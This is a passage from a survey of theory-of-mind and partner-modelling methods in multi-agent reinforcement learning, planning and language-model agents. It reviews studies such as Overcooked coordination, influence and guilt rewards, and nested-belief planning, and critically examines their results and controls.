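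| Reward, action and observation merged into one input | −48.94 | 78.68% |
| Average over recent steps instead of the latest | −49.37 | 61.67% |
| Predicts actions but not observations | −49.93 | 72.08% |

The most accurate version also earned the highest return, but accuracy and return are weakly related. Across versions, accuracy varies by 24 percentage points and return by only about 2%. The version that predicted only actions was 10 points more accurate than the one that averaged over steps, yet earned a lower return.

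One likely reason is that accuracy weights every step equally, while the agent may need correct predictions for only one or two. Suppose a partner walks down a corridor for 19 steps and then turns towards one of two doors. A model that predicts every corridor step correctly but guesses the turn at random is 97.5% accurate. A model that gets four corridor steps wrong but always predicts the turn correctly is 80% accurate. Only the second model would save any steps in the two-door task, and it would save the full 1.5.

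### When does a predictor pay off?

*When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (Petran and Edelkamp, 2027), a grid study from October 2026, is the most detailed attempt to find out when prediction helps. In its competitive task, two agents race for food on an 11-by-11 grid. Each piece is worth 1 to the agent that reaches it first, or half to each if they arrive together. One map has five pieces close together in the middle, and the other has seven spread out behind walls. An agent sees either two or five cells around it, and never through walls. By symmetry, two equally good players should each get half the food.

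The learner uses a deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. A transformer takes up to 50 past observations and produces a heat map of where the rival is probably heading, which becomes an extra input to the DQN. After each episode, the food that the rival reached becomes the transformer's training label for the steps leading up to it. This labelling requires the rival's true positions and rewards, which a strict independent learner would not have.

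Petran and Edelkamp first trained the transformer on games between hand-written agents. When they skipped this stage, the early heat maps were little better than noise, and the DQN learned to ignore them and rarely started using them later.

The comparison agent was the same DQN without the heat map. Both agents trained against a hand-written "greedy" rival that goes for the nearest food. The researchers then tested them against the greedy rival, a "simple" one that commits to a random piece of food, and a "tracker" that sees the whole grid and tries to take the food nearest the learner. They also varied whether the DQN updated its values from one reward at a time or from the next three.

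The table shows how much more food the learner with the heat map collected per episode on the spread-out map. The "blanked" columns show the difference when the researchers replaced the heat map with zeros after training.

| Rival | Cells visible | Three rewards | Three rewards, blanked | One reward | One reward, blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 2 | +0.64 | −0.47 | +0.71 | +0.28 |
| Greedy | 5 | +0.41 | −0.07 | +1.50 | +0.84 |
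| Simple | 2 | +0.31 | −0.37 | +0.66 | +0.42 |
| Simple | 5 | +0.52 | +0.28 | +1.16 | +0.92 |
| Tracker | 2 | +0.12 | −0.26 | +0.52 | +0.52 |
| Tracker | 5 | +0.02 | −0.10 | +1.13 | +0.87 |

The largest gains came with one-reward updates, where the plain DQN often failed to learn properly. In all three of its training runs with a five-cell view, it ended up collecting less than half the food an equal player should get. The learner with the heat map never failed this way, and it kept much of its advantage when the heat map was blank. The opponent model seems to have helped mainly by making training more stable.

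A simpler change helped almost as much as the opponent model. With a five-cell view against the greedy rival, switching the plain DQN from one-reward to three-reward updates raised its score from about 1.7 to 3.1 pieces of food, a gain of 1.4. Adding the opponent model to the one-reward DQN instead raised the score by 1.5. As with hysteretic Q-learning, a better learning rule can provide much of the apparent benefit of a partner model.

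When both agents trained well, the heat map helped against the two foraging rivals but hardly at all against the tracker. Petran and Edelkamp explain that the learner can't see which target a forager has chosen, whereas the tracker's target is the learner itself. On the map with food close together, the heat map's advantage was at most 0.23 pieces wherever the plain DQN reached 90% of an equal share. Losing a race does little harm when there is more food nearby, much like a clash at the two doors when the penalty is small.

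The heat map also helped less when the learners had better information about the present. In another comparison on the spread-out map, both learners received a map of where they believed the food and the rival to be. With a five-cell view, the heat map's advantage, averaged over the greedy rival's two training settings, fell from 0.96 pieces to 0.04. With a two-cell view, it fell only from 0.90 to 0.60.

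Even the remaining gain may not come from modelling the rival's goal. The transformer sees up to 50 past observations and the plain DQN doesn't, so memory could account for some of the gain. The study has no recurrent baseline to rule this out, and blanking the heat map only after training can't rule it out either. Each setting also had only three runs, and results varied between them. The gain of 0.31 against the simple rival, for example, had a standard deviation of 0.31 between runs.

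Teammates also do better if they avoid heading for the same food, so similar conditions may apply to cooperative tasks. But nobody has tested this design with teammates, and a teammate that is learning would be harder to predict than a hand-coded rival.

### Three prediction tasks in Overcooked

Ruhdorfer (2023), in *Into the Minds of the Chefs*, did test auxiliary losses on a cooperative grid task. Pairs of agents cooked in two Overcooked kitchens while learning to predict up to three things about each other:

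- The partner's next action.
- Its next goal, defined as the next game event it would cause, such as picking up a tomato.
- The activations in its policy network.

The agents learned with a version of PPO that used a shared critic, so training was centralised. Each prediction loss had a weight of zero for the first ten rounds, since there is little point in predicting a partner that can't yet play, and 0.1 after that. Only one agent learned at a time, so it had a fixed partner to predict. After each round, there was a 20% chance of switching which agent learned.

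The table shows average rewards over 100 games. An agent's "own partner" is the agent it trained with, and "other partners" are agents trained with the other combinations of prediction tasks.

| Predictions | Asymmetric Advantages, own partner | Asymmetric Advantages, other partners | Many Orders, own partner | Many Orders, other partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 187.7 | 204.4 | 105.5 | 86.7 |
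| Goal | 192.9 | 174.4 | 109.6 | 48.3 |
| Goal and action | 224.3 | 157.7 | 115.8 | 58.7 |
| Goal, action and activations | 308.3 | 177.3 | 129.6 | 75.2 |

Every added prediction task raised the reward agents earned with their own partner, by up to 64% in one kitchen and 23% in the other. Independent learners could not get the full gain, because they have no access to each other's activations. Predicting only goals and actions raised the reward by 19% in the first kitchen and 10% in the second. These figures don't show how much results vary between training runs. There was also no control with shuffled targets, so the prediction tasks may have helped by improving the network's features in general.

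With other partners, all the agents that made predictions did worse than those that made none. Ruhdorfer concludes that the predicting agents had adapted too closely to their own partner's habits, much like the learners in the Prediction Game.

Ruhdorfer therefore also trained agents with varied populations of partners, using two existing methods, and tested them with scripted partners that never adapt. With one method, adding all three prediction tasks raised the average reward from 204.7 to 307.2. Nearly all of the gain came from Many Orders, where the reward rose from about 105 to 293. The baseline had trained badly in that layout and got no reward when paired with a copy of itself. In Asymmetric Advantages, the reward rose by only about 6%. With the other method, which deliberately includes partners with unusual preferences, the baseline already averaged 309.9, and adding prediction tasks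 made almost no difference.

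## Rewarding agents for predicting or changing each other's beliefs

An auxiliary loss improves an agent's predictions about its partner wherever the agent is, but it gives the agent no reason to go where its partner is easier to predict. An intrinsic reward can provide that reason. The learning method generates this reward itself and adds it to the task reward, so the agent learns to seek whatever raises the intrinsic reward.

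### Rewarding accurate predictions

Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reward each agent for predicting what the others believe:

r = r_task + λ r_tom

r_task is the task reward, λ sets the weight of the intrinsic reward, and r_tom is minus the agent's average error in predicting the agents' beliefs. The error is the squared difference for beliefs about quantities and the cross-entropy for beliefs about alternatives, such as whether a door is locked.

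An agent therefore loses the least reward in states where it can predict its partners well. Because it learns to maximise future reward, it also comes to value actions that lead to those states, such as keeping a partner in view.

With a cross-entropy error, yellow can get more reward by making red certain of something false. Even if yellow predicts red's belief about the door exactly, its error is 0.69 when red thinks the door is equally likely to be locked or unlocked, 0.33 when red is 90% sure, and 0 when red is certain. The error falls as red becomes more certain, whether or not red is right.

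Oguntola and colleagues tested the reward in a deception task on an open plane. One of two landmarks is the target, and two "good" agents earn more reward when one of them is close to it and an adversary is far from it. The good agents get information about their distance from the target, while the adversary has to guess which landmark it is from their movements. The table gives average rewards over five training runs. "Own beliefs" means that the agents' networks learned to infer facts about the world, such as which landmark is the target. Oguntola and colleagues call these first-order beliefs and predictions of another agent's beliefs second-order, although such predictions would usually count as first-order theory of mind.

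| Training | Good agents | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No beliefs | 1.889 | −15.32 |
| Own beliefs only | 2.209 | −15.17 |
| Good agents also rewarded for predicting beliefs | 2.760 | −17.78 |
| Adversary also rewarded for predicting beliefs | 1.636 | −14.01 |

Each side did better when it received the intrinsic reward. But the good agents are the deceivers here, and their gain seems to have come from misleading the adversary. The adversary's distance from the target is added to the good agents' reward and subtracted from the adversary's. The adversary's reward fell by 2.61. Its bonus or penalty for reaching a landmark can explain at most 2 of that, so its total distance from the target must have grown by at least 0.61. That is more than the good agents' gain of 0.55, so they did not get closer to the target.

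These results, which Oguntola and colleagues call preliminary, come from a single continuous environment. Training was centralised because calculating r_tom requires access to the other agents' beliefs. The agents also learned their own beliefs from true labels. A strictly independent learner would have neither those labels nor access to other agents' beliefs.

### Rewarding influence on a partner's actions

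Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reward agents for changing what others do. After each move, agent k compares its partner's likely actions with what they would have been on average if k had acted differently. The influence reward is

c = Σⱼ D_KL[ p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) ]

The first term inside the brackets is the probability that partner j takes each action, given its view sⱼ and the action k took. The second is the average of those probabilities over all the actions k could have taken, weighted by how likely k was to take each one. D_KL measures how much the two differ, and is 0 if k's choice did not affect j's probabilities.

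Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may influence others without cooperating. For example, suppose yellow goes through a one-cell doorway with probability 0.9 if red waits and 0.1 if red blocks the way. If red does each half the time, yellow's average probability of going through is 0.5. Red then receives an influence reward of 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.37, whether it waits or blocks the way.

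In the simplest version, agents had access to each other's policies during training. In another version, each agent trained separately and used its own network to predict every agent's next action. An agent received the influence reward only for partners it could see, because its predictions about the ones out of view were less reliable.

Jaques and colleagues used two grid games with five agents, each earning its own reward for eating apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, which earns nothing. In Harvest, they grow back more slowly when fewer are left nearby. The baseline is A3C, an ordinary actor-critic method. Inequity-averse agents, from earlier work, see everyone's rewards and lose some of their own when these are unequal. The table gives the group's total reward:

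| Method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| A3C | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, using partners' actual policies | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, using a learned partner model | 392 | 588 |

With learned partner models, agents earned more than four times as much reward as the baseline in Cleanup but only 21% more in Harvest. Jaques and colleagues also trained agents with the same prediction network but no influence reward. These agents did better than the baseline but worse than the influence agents, so the influence reward improved performance beyond what the auxiliary prediction task did alone.

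It is harder to tell whether accurate predictions mattered. In Cleanup, agents that used a learned model of their partners earned twice as much as agents that used their partners' actual policies, but other differences may explain this. For example, in the best version with actual policies, only one of the five agents acted as an influencer, and the agents it influenced also received the reward.

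The scores come from the best settings found in a search, with five runs each. In Harvest, Jaques and colleagues excluded runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples, because that failure raises the group's total by leaving more apples to regrow. Every agent received the others' previous actions, even when those agents were out of sight, so the learning was not strictly independent. Because each agent had its own reward, a higher total may reflect restraint more than coordination on a shared goal.

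Later results are mixed. *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Heemskerk, 2020) combined curiosity with empowerment, a reward for having control over what happens next, and found no conclusive effect in the same two games. Its agents used PPO without tuning. *PIMAEX* (Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues, 2025) also draws on curiosity and influence, and aims to improve exploration.

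*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) replaces influence with an estimate of how well others are doing, from which red could tell whether it had helped or blocked yellow. Each agent makes this estimate by learning what earns it reward and applying that knowledge to the others' observations and actions. All the agents are PPO learners with separate networks, but they can see each other's observations during training.

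In Mohamed and colleagues' version of Cleanup, plain PPO agents rarely cleaned. Agents that estimated each other's rewards and were averse to inequality in those estimates each took about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning. Together they collected about 12% fewer apples than the most productive group, whose agents used each other's true rewards. The poorest agent in that more productive group earned nothing.

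### Guilt about letting a partner down

*Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020) bases the reward on what an agent thinks its partner expects. Two agents on a 4-by-4 grid can hunt a stag or hares. Each agent earns 4 if they catch the stag together and 2 if both catch hares. If only one goes for a hare, it earns 3 and the other gets nothing.

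Each agent estimates how likely its partner is to cooperate, and how likely the partner thinks the agent itself is to cooperate. From these it calculates φ, the reward it thinks its partner expects. If the partner earns less than φ, the agent loses reward:

r_guilt = −θ max(0, φ − r_partner)

where θ is the agent's sensitivity to guilt. If both estimates are 80%, φ is 3.12. If both are 20%, it is 1.92. With θ set to 3, the agent's total reward is:

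| Agent hunts / partner hunts | Without guilt | Guilt, φ = 3.12 | Guilt, φ = 1.92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag / stag | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Hare / stag | 3 | −6.36 | −2.76 |
| Stag / hare | 0 | −0.36 | 0 |
| Hare / hare | 2 | −1.36 | 2 |

When φ is 3.12, hunting the stag is better whatever the partner does. When φ is 1.92, an agent whose partner hunts hares should also hunt hares, just as it should without guilt. The agents' beliefs therefore determine whether guilt can make them switch from hunting hares to hunting the stag.

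Nguyen and colleagues trained agents with PPO, and the purely self-interested ones failed to cooperate whether they started near the stag or the hares. Guilt-averse and inequity-averse agents did about equally well when they started near the stag. When they started near the hares, the guilt-averse agents learned to cooperate faster, and those that kept updating their estimate of what their partner thought of them learned fastest.

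Comparing the guilt-averse agents that updated this estimate with those that didn't comes close to isolating the effect of the belief, since both kinds receive a guilt penalty. But the estimate also sets the size of the penalty, so agents that never update it may have a weaker incentive. The agents also saw the whole grid, knew their partner's payoffs, and were told after each episode whether their partner had cooperated. Independent learners would have to infer this information.

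The same researchers then added guilt to agents that already had an influence-based exploration reward. On a 10-by-10 island, these agents learned sooner to attack a dangerous beast together.

### Rewarding informative actions

An agent can also earn reward for improving its partner's beliefs. In Tian, Zou and colleagues' *Learning to Communicate Implicitly by Actions* (2020), each agent holds private information, and its partner infers it from the agent's actions. The communication reward is

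r_c = ln b_new − ln b_best

where b_new is the probability the partner now gives to the truth and b_best is the highest it has given so far. Raising it from one third to two thirds earns 0.69. If it then drops to one half, the agent loses 0.29, and restoring it to two thirds earns nothing. Unlike r_tom, this reward depends on whether the partner is right.

Tian and colleagues used the reward in a very simple card game and then in the bidding phase of bridge, where partners use their bids to convey what they hold. In bridge, agents with the reward learned more slowly at first but eventually bid better than the same agents without it, on average over six runs. Training was centralised, and the agents shared their networks.

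In a distributed version, a guide and a listener move on an open plane with three landmarks. Only the guide knows which landmark is the listener's goal, and it can't send messages. Each agent has its own belief model, trained on different data, and the guide uses its model to judge what the listener would infer from its actions. Over five runs, guides with the reward learned to approach the goal, and listeners learned to follow them. Without the reward, listeners ignored the guide and went to the middle of the landmarks.

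The guide's partner did not need a belief model, because an ordinary reinforcement-learning listener could also learn to follow the guide. The guide may not have needed one either, because a plain bonus for approaching the listener's goal might have produced the same behaviour. Tian and colleagues did not test such a bonus.

*Theory of Mind for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Hanabi* (Fuchs, Chadwick and colleagues, 2021) adapted the reward to Hanabi without revealing hidden cards during training. An agent sees its partner's hand, so it can compare the actual cards with its estimate of what the partner believes about them. It earns reward for hints that bring the estimated belief closer to the actual cards.

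Giving agents these estimates as an input did not improve their scores over the baseline, but adding the reward improved them by about two points out of a possible 25 in the five-player game. The estimates seem to have been more useful for deciding what to reward than as information for the policy.

### Beliefs or better exploration?

Any intrinsic reward can change where agents go. Agents in the laser grid rarely explored beyond the beams, so a bonus that happened to draw them further could have raised completion even if they didn't use anyone's beliefs. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) investigates a related possibility in Hanabi, that exploration bonuses give agents the experience they need to learn more specific intrinsic rewards.

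Mohamed and colleagues included a control whose extra reward depended only on the agent's own outcomes. In a game similar to Harvest, this control scored highest on a measure that combines the group's total with how evenly agents share it. A reward designed around other agents may therefore help for reasons unrelated to those agents.

The most informative comparison comes from Nguyen, Le and colleagues, in *Social Motivation for Modelling Other Agents under Partial Observability in Decentralised Training*. They rewarded a learner for keeping its partner in view and trained it with and without a partner model. The learner used only its own observations, even in training. On an open plane, two agents faced a variant of LIAM's colour task, in which each needs the other's messages to find its landmark. The table gives the team's average reward, so numbers closer to zero are better:

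| | No reward for seeing partner | Reward for seeing partner |
|---|---|---|
| No partner model | −17.72 | −17.66 |
| Partner model | −17.39 | −16.82 |

The reward added 0.56 with a partner model but only 0.06 without one. It probably did more than improve exploration in general, since that should have helped both learners. Most of the gain came from the partner getting closer to its landmark, which suggests that the learner was sending better messages. But the partner model also included a recurrent encoder, so memory may account for part of the difference.

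Other intrinsic rewards helped less. With the same partner model, novelty and surprise bonuses each added about 0.12, and an influence reward added 0.20. The reward for seeing the partner also raised returns in a foraging game on a grid, but that test had no version without a partner model. In both tasks, only one agent learned, and its partners had fixed policies.

This reward encourages agents to gather evidence about their partners. One version of it increases when the learner's predictions are poor, whereas r_tom is highest when predictions are already good. Nguyen, Le and colleagues warn that an agent rewarded for accurate predictions could move to an empty area, where there is little to predict. An agent trained with r_tom might similarly stay in situations where its partners never learn anything new.

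A better control would keep the network, the belief predictor and the average size of the intrinsic reward the same, and change only which prediction earns the reward. One group of agents would be rewarded for predicting a partner's belief, and the other for predicting the partner's next position. Both groups would have a reason to watch their partners, but only the first would need to represent their partners' beliefs.

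As in the false-belief test, the partner would sometimes have to be mistaken. The task should also be fully cooperative, so that agents can't gain by deceiving an opponent. If agents rewarded for predicting positions completed as many episodes as those rewarded for predicting beliefs, the benefit would have come from watching partners more closely. None of these studies included a control group rewarded for predicting positions.

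## Planning with beliefs about beliefs

Most agents that reason explicitly about a partner's beliefs are planners or language models, not reinforcement learners. A planner is given the rules of the environment and chooses moves by working out their consequences. Researchers can test a partner model in a planner without any training, but the results may not hold for agents that must learn everything by trial and error.

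### Inferring a goal from one step

A planner can infer a partner's goal by asking how likely the partner's last move would have been under each possible goal. Researchers call this inverse planning. The usual assumption is that an agent with goal g takes action a in state s with probability

P(a | s, g) ∝ exp( β Q_g(s, a) )

where Q_g(s, a) is the value of that action to an agent with that goal, and β sets how reliably the agent picks its best move. At β = 0 it moves at random. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal:

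P(g | s, a) ∝ P(a | s, g) P(g)

Suppose yellow watches red on an open grid. One gem is three cells west of red and another is three cells north. Each step carries a penalty of 1, β is 1, and yellow initially gives each gem a 50% probability of being red's goal. Red then moves west.

- If red wants the western gem, moving west gets it there in 3 steps. Standing still first would make it 4, and any other move would make it 5. The probability of moving west is e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + e⁻⁴ + 3e⁻⁵), or 0.56.
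- If red wants the northern gem, moving west is one of the three worst moves, with a probability of 0.08.

The posterior probability that red's goal is the western gem is 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.08), or 88%. A second step west raises it to 99%. If red had stood still, yellow would have learned nothing, because standing still is equally likely under both goals. If yellow assumed a β of 0.5, the first step would raise the probability only to 73%.

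*Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) reverses this calculation, choosing an animated character's moves so that a viewer can tell what it is trying to do. A grid-world agent could also choose moves that show its partner what it is trying to do.

The update needs a value for every action under every goal. A planner can calculate these values, but an independent learner has to learn them or, as in Self Other-Modeling, assume that its partner's values are like its own.

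### The cost of nesting

If the partner also has private information, the agent may need to infer what the partner believes. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011) models this with the interactive POMDP, which treats the partner's beliefs as part of the hidden state. In its main example, a tiger is behind one of two doors. At each step, an agent can open a door or listen. Listening reduces the agent's reward by 1, and the agent hears the growl from the correct side 85% of the time.

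Suppose neither agent knows where the tiger is, both listen, and the first hears a growl on the left. It now believes with 85% probability that the tiger is behind the left door. The probability that its partner also heard a growl on the left, and so also thinks the tiger is more likely to be there, is 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15, or 74.5%.

This knowledge doesn't help when only one step is left to plan. With three steps left, it gives the agent a higher expected reward than treating its partner as random noise. In one case, the agent could predict with 97% confidence that its partner would listen again, while under the noise model the probability was always 80%.

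But the computation needed to plan with nested beliefs grows exponentially with the depth of nesting, and also with the planning horizon and the complexity of the state, according to *Learning from Humans as an I-POMDP* (2012). If an agent considers ten possible beliefs at each level and has to solve a planning problem for each, one level of nesting takes 10 solutions, two take 100 and three take 1,000. Nested beliefs are also difficult to write down, because a doubly nested belief may need an indefinite number of variables. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) explains this problem and uses only specific examples of such beliefs in its experiments.

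Planning takes much less computation when every agent can see the whole state. Hoang and Low (2013) show in *Interactive POMDP Lite* that the computation then grows only in proportion to the depth of reasoning. An agent reasoning at level k solves 2k planning problems, because there are no private beliefs to enumerate and it can reuse the solutions from lower levels. Hoang and Low extend this method to partially observable tasks by assuming that the partner sees everything, which saves a great deal of computation but rules out a partner with a false belief. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* avoids nested beliefs by representing all the agents' first-order beliefs as a single point in a low-dimensional space.

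### Learning a single nested level

The method of Yuan, Fu and colleagues is closer to reinforcement learning than the planners are. Each agent learns Q-values that depend on two beliefs: what private information its partner has, and what the partner believes about the agent's own private information. The second belief is a single best estimate rather than a distribution over possible beliefs. Agents take turns learning while their partners stay fixed.

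In their kitchen game, which has no spatial layout, only the chef knows which of four dishes to make. The chef and an assistant take turns picking ingredients, and one wrong pick ends the game. Agents with nested beliefs succeeded in 95.2% of games, compared with 69.8% for recurrent Q-learners that all updated at once. In a second game, two agents with private timetables had to find a free slot for a meeting. Agents with nested beliefs succeeded in 94.8% of these games, and the Q-learners in 42.0%.

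These gaps can't be attributed to nested beliefs alone. The agents took turns to learn, which removes much of the non-stationarity. Training was also centralised, since agents revealed their private information after each game and supplied rounded versions of their beliefs as training targets. COMA, a centrally trained method with no belief model, did just as well at scheduling (94.9%).

An ablation by Yuan, Fu and colleagues gives better evidence. They replaced the nested belief with an ordinary memory variable and tested agents with partners from another training run. Success fell from 92.5% to 88.0% in the kitchen and from 70.3% to 61.2% in scheduling. The nested belief seems to have helped moderately in games where one agent has to communicate with the other through its moves.

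### Planning teams in grid kitchens

Lim, Tio and Ong (2020), in *Improving Multi-Agent Cooperation using Theory of Mind*, compared planners with and without theory of mind in a version of Overcooked. Every planner sees the whole kitchen. A planner without theory of mind chooses a subtask, such as fetching an onion, by weighing a preset reward against the distance, and then takes the shortest path. A planner with theory of mind also infers its partner's subtask from the partner's last move. If both have chosen the same subtask and the partner is closer, the planner switches to another.

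Pairs of agents played in five kitchens for 500 steps each, with 30 runs for every combination of planners. Each dish earned up to 150 points, minus one for each step it took. Replacing one plain planner with a theory-of-mind planner raised the average score by 26.8 points (95% confidence interval 16.5 to 37.1), and replacing the other added another 60.9 (50.2 to 71.6). Pairs of plain planners averaged about 488 points, so replacing both raised the score by about 18%. The percentage gain was largest in kitchens where subtasks were far apart and a duplicated trip wasted more steps.

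Lim and colleagues also tested teams of three and four agents. Theory-of-mind planners improved team performance more when their teammates also had theory of mind, though the four-agent teams had only two runs per kitchen. In a further test, 28 people who played with a theory-of-mind planner scored 121.8 points more than 27 who played with a planner without theory of mind.

The researchers note that the planner's rule amounts to leaving a subtask to whichever agent is closer. They did not test a planner that only compared distances, so it is unclear how much the Bayesian inference contributed.

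*Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents Bayesian Delegation, a method in which each agent keeps a probability for every way of assigning agents to subtasks. If a red agent and a yellow agent have two subtasks, chopping and plating, there are four assignments: red chops while yellow plates, yellow chops while red plates, both chop, or both plate. The prior favours assignments that take less time, and the agent updates the probabilities after each move it observes. It then acts on the most likely assignment. If that assignment puts both agents on one subtask, the agent plans as though it controlled both and carries out its own part, which allows agents to pass food over a counter.

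The tests covered three kitchens and three recipes, with 20 random seeds and a limit of 100 steps:

| Planner | Steps, two agents | Steps, three agents | Subtasks finished, two agents | Subtasks finished, three agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 34.5 | 98% | 96% |
| Same prior, never updated | 37.6 | 41.3 | 95% | 92% |
| Equal prior, updated | 50.4 | 56.8 | 94% | 91% |
| Never shares a subtask | 71.6 | 67.2 | 61% | 67% |
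| Ignores partners | 71.1 | 75.9 | 57% | 62% |

Bayesian Delegation took half as many steps as the planner that ignores partners. However, that planner can't arrange to hand anything over, so it fails in a kitchen where a counter separates the agents. The planner that never updates is a much better control, because it has the same prior and plans the same way. Compared with this control, watching the partner saved only 2.3 steps with two agents, which is about the size of the statistical uncertainty. With three agents it saved 6.8 steps, which is harder to attribute to chance.

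A sensible prior about who would do what helped more than updating beliefs by watching the other agents. Planners that started from equal probabilities took 15 more steps with two agents and 22 more with three, even though they did update.

Updating helped most when agents made a salad in the divided kitchen. The last steps can be done in three orders, and neither agent can finish alone, so they have to settle on the same order. Agents that never updated often got stuck when they held objects that had to be combined, because neither put its object down for the other to use.

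### A three-by-three test

Active inference is a theory in which agents choose actions they expect to bring preferred observations and reduce their uncertainty. In *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025) gave one such agent a separate model of its partner's beliefs and had it plan three steps ahead on a 3-by-3 grid. The partner had no model of this kind.

In the first task, the agents start in opposite corners and must swap places. The shortest path for both goes through the centre, and agents that collide are stuck permanently. Two plain agents met in the centre and failed, while the theory-of-mind agent predicted its partner's route and went around. In the second task, both agents knew of the same apple. Two plain agents both went for it, while the theory-of-mind agent left it to its partner and found another.

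Pitliya and colleagues present these as single illustrations, without repeated runs or statistics. The second result depended partly on luck, because apples appear with a probability of 25% per step. If that applies to each cell, an empty cell has about a 58% chance of growing an apple within three steps. The modelling agent also knew its partner's goals in advance. The non-modelling agent assumed that the other agent moves at random, which is a weak baseline, since an ordinary Q-learner could learn to avoid the centre after enough collisions.

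The method would also be hard to scale. Each agent has nine moves in the corner-swapping task, so two agents have 81 joint moves per step and about 531,000 possible sequences over three steps. Three agents would have about 387 million. The planner prunes unlikely branches, but Pitliya and colleagues say the computation required still grows exponentially with the number of agents.

### When both agents yield

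Only one agent had theory of mind in those tests. If both have it, they can get in each other's way, because each responds sensibly to a wrong prediction about the other. Suppose red and yellow reach opposite sides of a one-cell doorway at the same moment. Each predicts that the other will go through, so both wait. Each then predicts that the other will wait again, so both step forward and block each other. Then both wait again, and the cycle repeats.

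The outcome depends on each agent's order of theory of mind. A zeroth-order agent ignores its partner and goes. A first-order agent expects its partner to go, so it waits. A second-order agent expects its partner to wait, so it goes. An agent gets through only when exactly one of the two is first-order.

In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found this pattern among language-model agents. Pairs of Llama 3.3 70B agents played two small grid games, in which each agent had to reach its own target without blocking the other, and Overcooked in a symmetrical kitchen. The table gives the average number of steps over 30 runs, combining both ways of assigning the two orders to the players. A failed run counts as the step limit, which is 30 in the grid games and 100 in Overcooked.

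| Orders of the two agents | Grid game 1 | Grid game 2 | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 and 1 | 23.4 | 30.0 | 96.4 |
| 2 and 2 | 29.7 | 30.0 | 83.5 |
| 0 and 2 | 29.1 | 30.0 | 97.1 |
| 0 and 1 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 44.0 |
| 1 and 2 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 50.0 |

Pairs of zeroth-order agents almost always failed. Giving one agent theory of mind made the pair succeed quickly, but giving it to both removed most or all of that improvement.

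Mu and colleagues then built an agent that estimates its partner's order. It simulates partners of orders 0, 1 and 2, checks which simulations matched the real partner's moves, and responds accordingly. In one version, the agent multiplies an order's weight by e⁻¹, or 0.37, each time the prediction for that order is wrong. If the partner waits at the doorway, the predictions for orders 0 and 2 are both wrong, and the probability of order 1 rises from 33% to 58%.

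This agent did nearly as well with each fixed-order partner as a correctly matched agent would. Two adaptive agents that always trusted whichever predictor had done best so far failed to coordinate in most grid games, averaging 20.9 and 27.2 steps, because they kept adjusting to each other in the same way. Two that chose among the orders at random, in proportion to the weights, averaged 7.6 and 8.6 steps.

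Mismatched orders hurt coordination less when the agents had more ways to succeed and behaved less predictably. In a repeated game where two agents had to choose different options, two first-order agents scored 0 out of 75 with two options, but 54 with three options and more random outputs.

### Identical agents

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested the doorway problem on a larger scale in *Theory of Scene*. Two copies of one language model have to collect eight targets in ten steps without communicating. In some tasks, an agent gets a target only if its partner chooses a different one. In others, both agents have to choose the same target at the same time. Mixed tasks combine the two rules. The table shows success rates over 150 episodes per setting. Where only one agent predicts, the range covers both ways of assigning the roles.

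| Pair | Must split up | Must meet | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither predicts its partner | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% |
| Both predict | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% |
| One predicts | 74.0–97.3% | 88.7–94.7% | 73.3–81.3% |
| Theory of Scene | 99.3% | 100% | 99.3% |

Predicting their partner's target helped agents when they had to split up and hurt when they had to meet. Yet their predictions were correct over 90% of the time when they had to meet and only about 30% of the time when they had to split up, and seeing the partner's earlier choices didn't help.

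Some of this would happen with any identical agents. If two agents choose independently from the same probabilities over K targets, they pick different ones with probability at most 1 − 1/K. To finish in the minimum four steps, they have to pick different targets with eight, six, four and then two left. The probability of this is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or 27%. Reasoning about the partner doesn't change this limit as long as both agents reason from the same information to the same probabilities.

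Theory of Scene overcomes the limit by labelling one agent the leader and the other the follower. Both agents compute the same division of the targets from what both can see, and each takes the share assigned to its label. The method solved all of the splitting tasks with different labels, compared with 0.7% with identical labels and no randomness. Bayesian Delegation avoids the problem similarly. Its assignments name each agent, and both agents update them from the same public record, so they tend to settle on one assignment that gives them different jobs.

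A better model of the partner can still help language-model agents that play Overcooked together. In *ToM2Vec*, Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to produce ten numerical vectors that match its partner's internal activity while the partner reasons. The average score over 30 seeds rose from 94.7 to 106.7, about half the gain from reading the partner's actual intentions (117.7). Mu and colleagues' adaptive method scored 98.9. However, training the ToM2Vec model requires access to the partner's private reasoning, which independent learners do not have.

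### Planners, language models and trial-and-error learners

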